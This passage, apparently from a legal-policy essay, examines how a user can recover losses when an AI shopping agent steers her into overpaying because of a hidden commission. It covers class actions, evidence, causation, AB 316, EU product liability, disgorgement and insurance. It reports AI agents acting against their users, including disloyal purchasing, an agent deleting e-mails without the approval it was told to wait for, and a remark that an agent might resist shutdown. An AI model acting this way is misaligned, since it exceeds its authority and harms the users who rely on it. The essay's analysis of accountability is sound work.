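A regulator can order a provider to hand over its system prompts and commission contracts, but Mara has only a receipt for a $450 laptop, a price below her limit. To get back the $25 she overpaid, she has to notice the loss, find evidence of what happened, show which company caused it, and win a remedy worth the effort from a defendant that can pay. Most people with claims like hers will never notice the loss, because nothing about the purchase looks wrong.

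### When a loss is too small to sue over

Even if she finds out about the $425 offer, suing over $25 makes little sense. California charges $30 to file a small claim of this size, and she would get the fee back only if she won. But if a million users each overpaid $25, the favoured sellers gained $25 million in total, and a provider on a 20% commission collected $90 million.

A class action lets one user sue for everyone in the same position. It suits this case fairly well, because the same system prompt and commission deals affected every purchase. Spending $3 million on lawyers and experts is also reasonable when $25 million is at stake. But some users bought laptops and others headphones, and some got the best price anyway. A court may refuse to treat them as one class unless the provider's records show who overpaid and by how much.

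In the United States, an arbitration clause can block a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced a clause that required them to arbitrate individually, although California law treated many such bans on class actions as unfair. The dissenting justices doubted that any lawyer would take a case worth $30.22.

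Lawyers later used these clauses against the companies that wrote them by filing thousands of individual claims together. The company usually pays most of the arbitrator's fees, so this can cost it more than a class action. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed more than 75,000 claims over its Echo speakers. Other companies have rewritten their terms so that such claims proceed in small batches, and getting through them all can take years.

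In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a group of consumers. Many member states require each consumer to sign up first, which few people will do to recover €25.

Mara's arbitration clause does not bind a regulator, which can also act for people who never complain. British car dealers arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders, often without disclosing them properly. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that the dealers owed those customers no fiduciary duty, though one borrower won because his loan was unfair under consumer credit law. Two months later the financial regulator proposed a compensation scheme that it expected to pay about £8.2 billion, or roughly £700 per loan.

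Public enforcement is difficult because breaches are hard to detect. As Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, the Federal Trade Commission's AI cases in 2024 targeted exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". Advertisements are public, but only the provider and its partners can read a system prompt or a commission contract.

### Getting the evidence

Suppose a lawyer does take Mara's case. The AI agent may have bought the $450 laptop because of a bug, because the provider never tested the agent properly, or because a seller paid to get the sale. Cheong and colleagues observe that, without internal logs and the developer's prompts, carelessness, recklessness and a deliberate trade-off are hard for an outsider to tell apart.

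The shop's records may not help either. AI agents often use their user's login, so the shop sees only Mara, and nothing in its files connects the purchase to the company that steered it. A US court can order the provider to produce documents, but usually only after the claimant has filed a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible, and those facts may be in the documents she is asking for.

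Cheong and colleagues propose three kinds of record:

- which company shaped the system at each stage;
- when a provider's rules overrode a user's instructions;
- which incentives conflicted with the user's goals.

The last would help Mara most, but a provider that hides its commissions is unlikely to write an honest account of them. A duty to keep logs therefore needs a penalty for missing ones. For example, if the provider cannot produce a log of the offers its AI agent found, the court could presume that the agent found the $425 one.

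Trust law already does something similar for Jonas. Courts generally resolve doubts against a trustee that kept poor records, so a trust company without a log of its AI agent's trades would be in a weak position.

Presumptions can also favour providers. SB 813, a bill before California's legislature in 2025, would have presumed that a developer was not liable if an approved private body had certified its AI model. Who pays the certifier and what it tests would then matter even more.

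### Which company caused the loss?

Kolt calls the next difficulty the "many hands" problem, because any of the companies that trained, hosted or instructed the AI agent may be at fault. A claimant normally has to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose there is a 40% probability that the training caused the loss, a 35% probability that the system prompt did and a 25% probability that the hosting company's filters did, with a different company responsible for each. One of the three companies certainly caused the loss, but the claimant can't show a probability above 50% for any of them.

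Courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof in such cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He couldn't prove whose it was, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. The rule is fair when every defendant was careless, but if courts applied it to a whole chain of software companies, a careful company could have to pay for another's mistake. Cheong and colleagues warn against extending liability to companies with little control over the outcome.

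Another idea is to hold the provider liable in the way an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their jobs. Cheong and colleagues think that test fits AI agents badly because courts developed it for human failings. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), for example, a drunken sailor damaged a dry dock on his way back to his ship, and the court held the government responsible. An AI agent has no personal life separate from its work, so a court would have little to help it decide which of the agent's acts fall outside the job.

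Cheong and colleagues still accept that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. Kolt proposes a similar test, based on which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to repair it. He also points to section 7.05 of the Restatement, which makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising a legal agent. Lawmakers could write a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy or supervise AI agents.

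In Mara's case, these tests point to the company behind the shopping app. It chose the model, wrote the system prompt and signed the commission deal, and it can use its own contracts to recover money from its suppliers. Causation is easier to prove for a hidden commission than Cheong and colleagues' general account suggests, because the payment leaves a record. An honest mistake, such as misreading "under $500", is much harder to trace to one company.

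### Can a company blame its AI agent?

Kolt expects some companies to escape blame by pointing to how independently their AI agents act. A rule that tied liability to control would encourage this, because a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less.

Air Canada tried this defence in its chatbot case, calling the software a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline lost and had to pay the passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 analysis of a bill on the subject, reported no example of a defendant succeeding with such a defence.

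Under California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

Business groups feared that AB 316 would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and the Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets a defendant dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. Mara's provider could still blame the model's developer or her own vague instruction, and she would still have to prove every part of her claim. AB 316 therefore removes a defence that was already weak but does not solve her problems with evidence.

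The word "used" also covers Mara, so if her AI agent damaged a seller's website, she could not defend herself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. Jonas's trust company could not use that defence either if he sued it in California.

Recent court decisions also suggest that companies can be held responsible. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers, so Workday could be liable as well as its customers. In May 2025 the same court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age claims together. It has not decided whether Workday broke the law. The Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's assistant as a tool also suggests that responsibility lies with companies.

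### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. This revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and expressly covers software. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built the model.

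The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the Directive makes each easier to prove:

1. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

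The defendant may rebut these presumptions. If several companies are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them. No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

Two further rules deal with problems typical of AI agents. According to the Directive's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An outsider's contribution to the damage also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If hidden text on a web page exploited a defect in an AI agent, the manufacturer would still have to pay in full.

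The rules would do nothing for Mara's laptop, however, because they cover only certain kinds of damage to human beings and their belongings.

| What a defective AI agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Pays €450 for a laptop that costs €425 elsewhere | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Invests Jonas's trust badly | No, for the same reason |
| Turns off the heating in January, so that Mara's pipes burst | Yes, as damage to property |
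| Deletes her family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| Deletes files that she uses for work | No |

Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a case that shows how easily a claim can fall outside these limits. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her AI agent had deleted e-mails from her inbox, although she had told it only to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Under the new rules, she could claim for personal e-mails but not for any she used professionally. Her claim could also fail because the agent, OpenClaw, is open-source, and the Directive excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

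Not all national laws are ready. Germany's parliament passed its version on October 8, 2026. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules again in October, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act regulates companies and gives people who lose money, like Mara, no right to compensation.

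American product liability law has a similar gap. It generally does not cover purely financial losses, so Mara would need a claim for breach of contract, for breach of fiduciary duty or under a consumer statute.

### Damages or the provider's profit

Which of those claims she brings affects how much she can recover, because a disloyal fiduciary must give up its profit even if the person it acted for lost nothing.

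In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), investors bought a hotel in Monte Carlo for €211.5 million. The company negotiating for them had arranged to receive a €10 million commission from the seller without properly telling them. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the investors, who did not need to show that they had overpaid.

The table compares the two kinds of claim for Mara, assuming that the provider earned its $90 commission secretly.

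| What happened | Contract claim | Claim against a fiduciary |
|---|---|---|
| She paid $25 too much | $25, if the provider had promised the lowest price | $90, and probably her $25 as well |
| She paid the best price available | At most a token sum | $90 |
| A mistake cost her $400, with no commission involved | $240 under the most generous liability cap for a $20-a-month user | Probably the same, because a contract can usually limit liability for carelessness |

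Fiduciary status therefore helps most when the provider was disloyal and least when its software made an error. The two claims in the first row differ by $90 million across a million users.

A user who lost nothing may have trouble claiming that money in a federal class action. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for the false flags, because the agency had not sent the others' reports to anyone. A provider could argue that users who paid the best price suffered no real harm. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule that requires such harm.

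### Deterring the company behind the software

Kolt argues that legal penalties cannot deter an AI agent, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, and Cheong and colleagues agree. Kolt adds that designing an agent to care about these things could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

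All this is true, but liability need only deter the companies that can change the software. The California committee made this argument for AB 316, reasoning that companies have a financial reason to test and monitor their systems if they may have to pay for negligence. A company cannot feel guilt or go to prison either, but the law has long influenced companies through their money.

The sums have to be large enough, though. If a provider gains *G* from each disloyal sale and has to pay *F* with probability *q*, disloyalty stops paying only when

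*q* × *F* > *G*, or equivalently *F* > *G* / *q*.

If one user in 100 discovers the $90 commission and recovers $115, the provider pays an average of $1.15 per sale and keeps $88.85. If a regulator instead has a 10% chance of uncovering the whole scheme, the penalty must exceed $900 per sale to make the scheme unprofitable. Surrendering the $90 would not be enough, because a provider that was caught would be no worse off than if it had been honest. Fines or punitive damages have to make up the difference, unless better logs make detection much more likely.

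When an agent makes a mistake, liability for negligence usually extends only to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict. Strict liability would give providers a reason to look for faults nobody has foreseen. But it would also make them pay for some faults they could not have prevented, and users would bear part of that cost through higher prices.

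### Finding a defendant who can pay

A user who wins a judgment can recover only what the provider is able to pay. If a small provider has $2 million and owes a million users $25 each, Mara and the other users get $2 each. She would be in a stronger position in England, where, under the rule in the *FHR* case, a secret commission belongs to the principal from the start. If the money is still traceable, she can claim it ahead of the provider's ordinary creditors.

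Insurance is the usual way to cover losses from mistakes. Lawmakers could require a provider to carry it before its AI agent handles other people's money, as most places require of drivers. The insurer could demand logs, tests and spending limits, and charge more for an AI agent that often made mistakes.

In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. But since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A provider may therefore have insurance that does not cover its main product.

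Insurance is also a poor remedy for disloyalty. Insurers generally do not cover deliberate wrongdoing or repay profits that a company should never have made, so a policy might cover a mistaken $900 purchase but not the hidden $90 commission. Jonas has a larger sum at stake and a trustee he can question, so he should ask the trust company whether its professional liability policy covers losses caused by its AI agent, and up to what amount.
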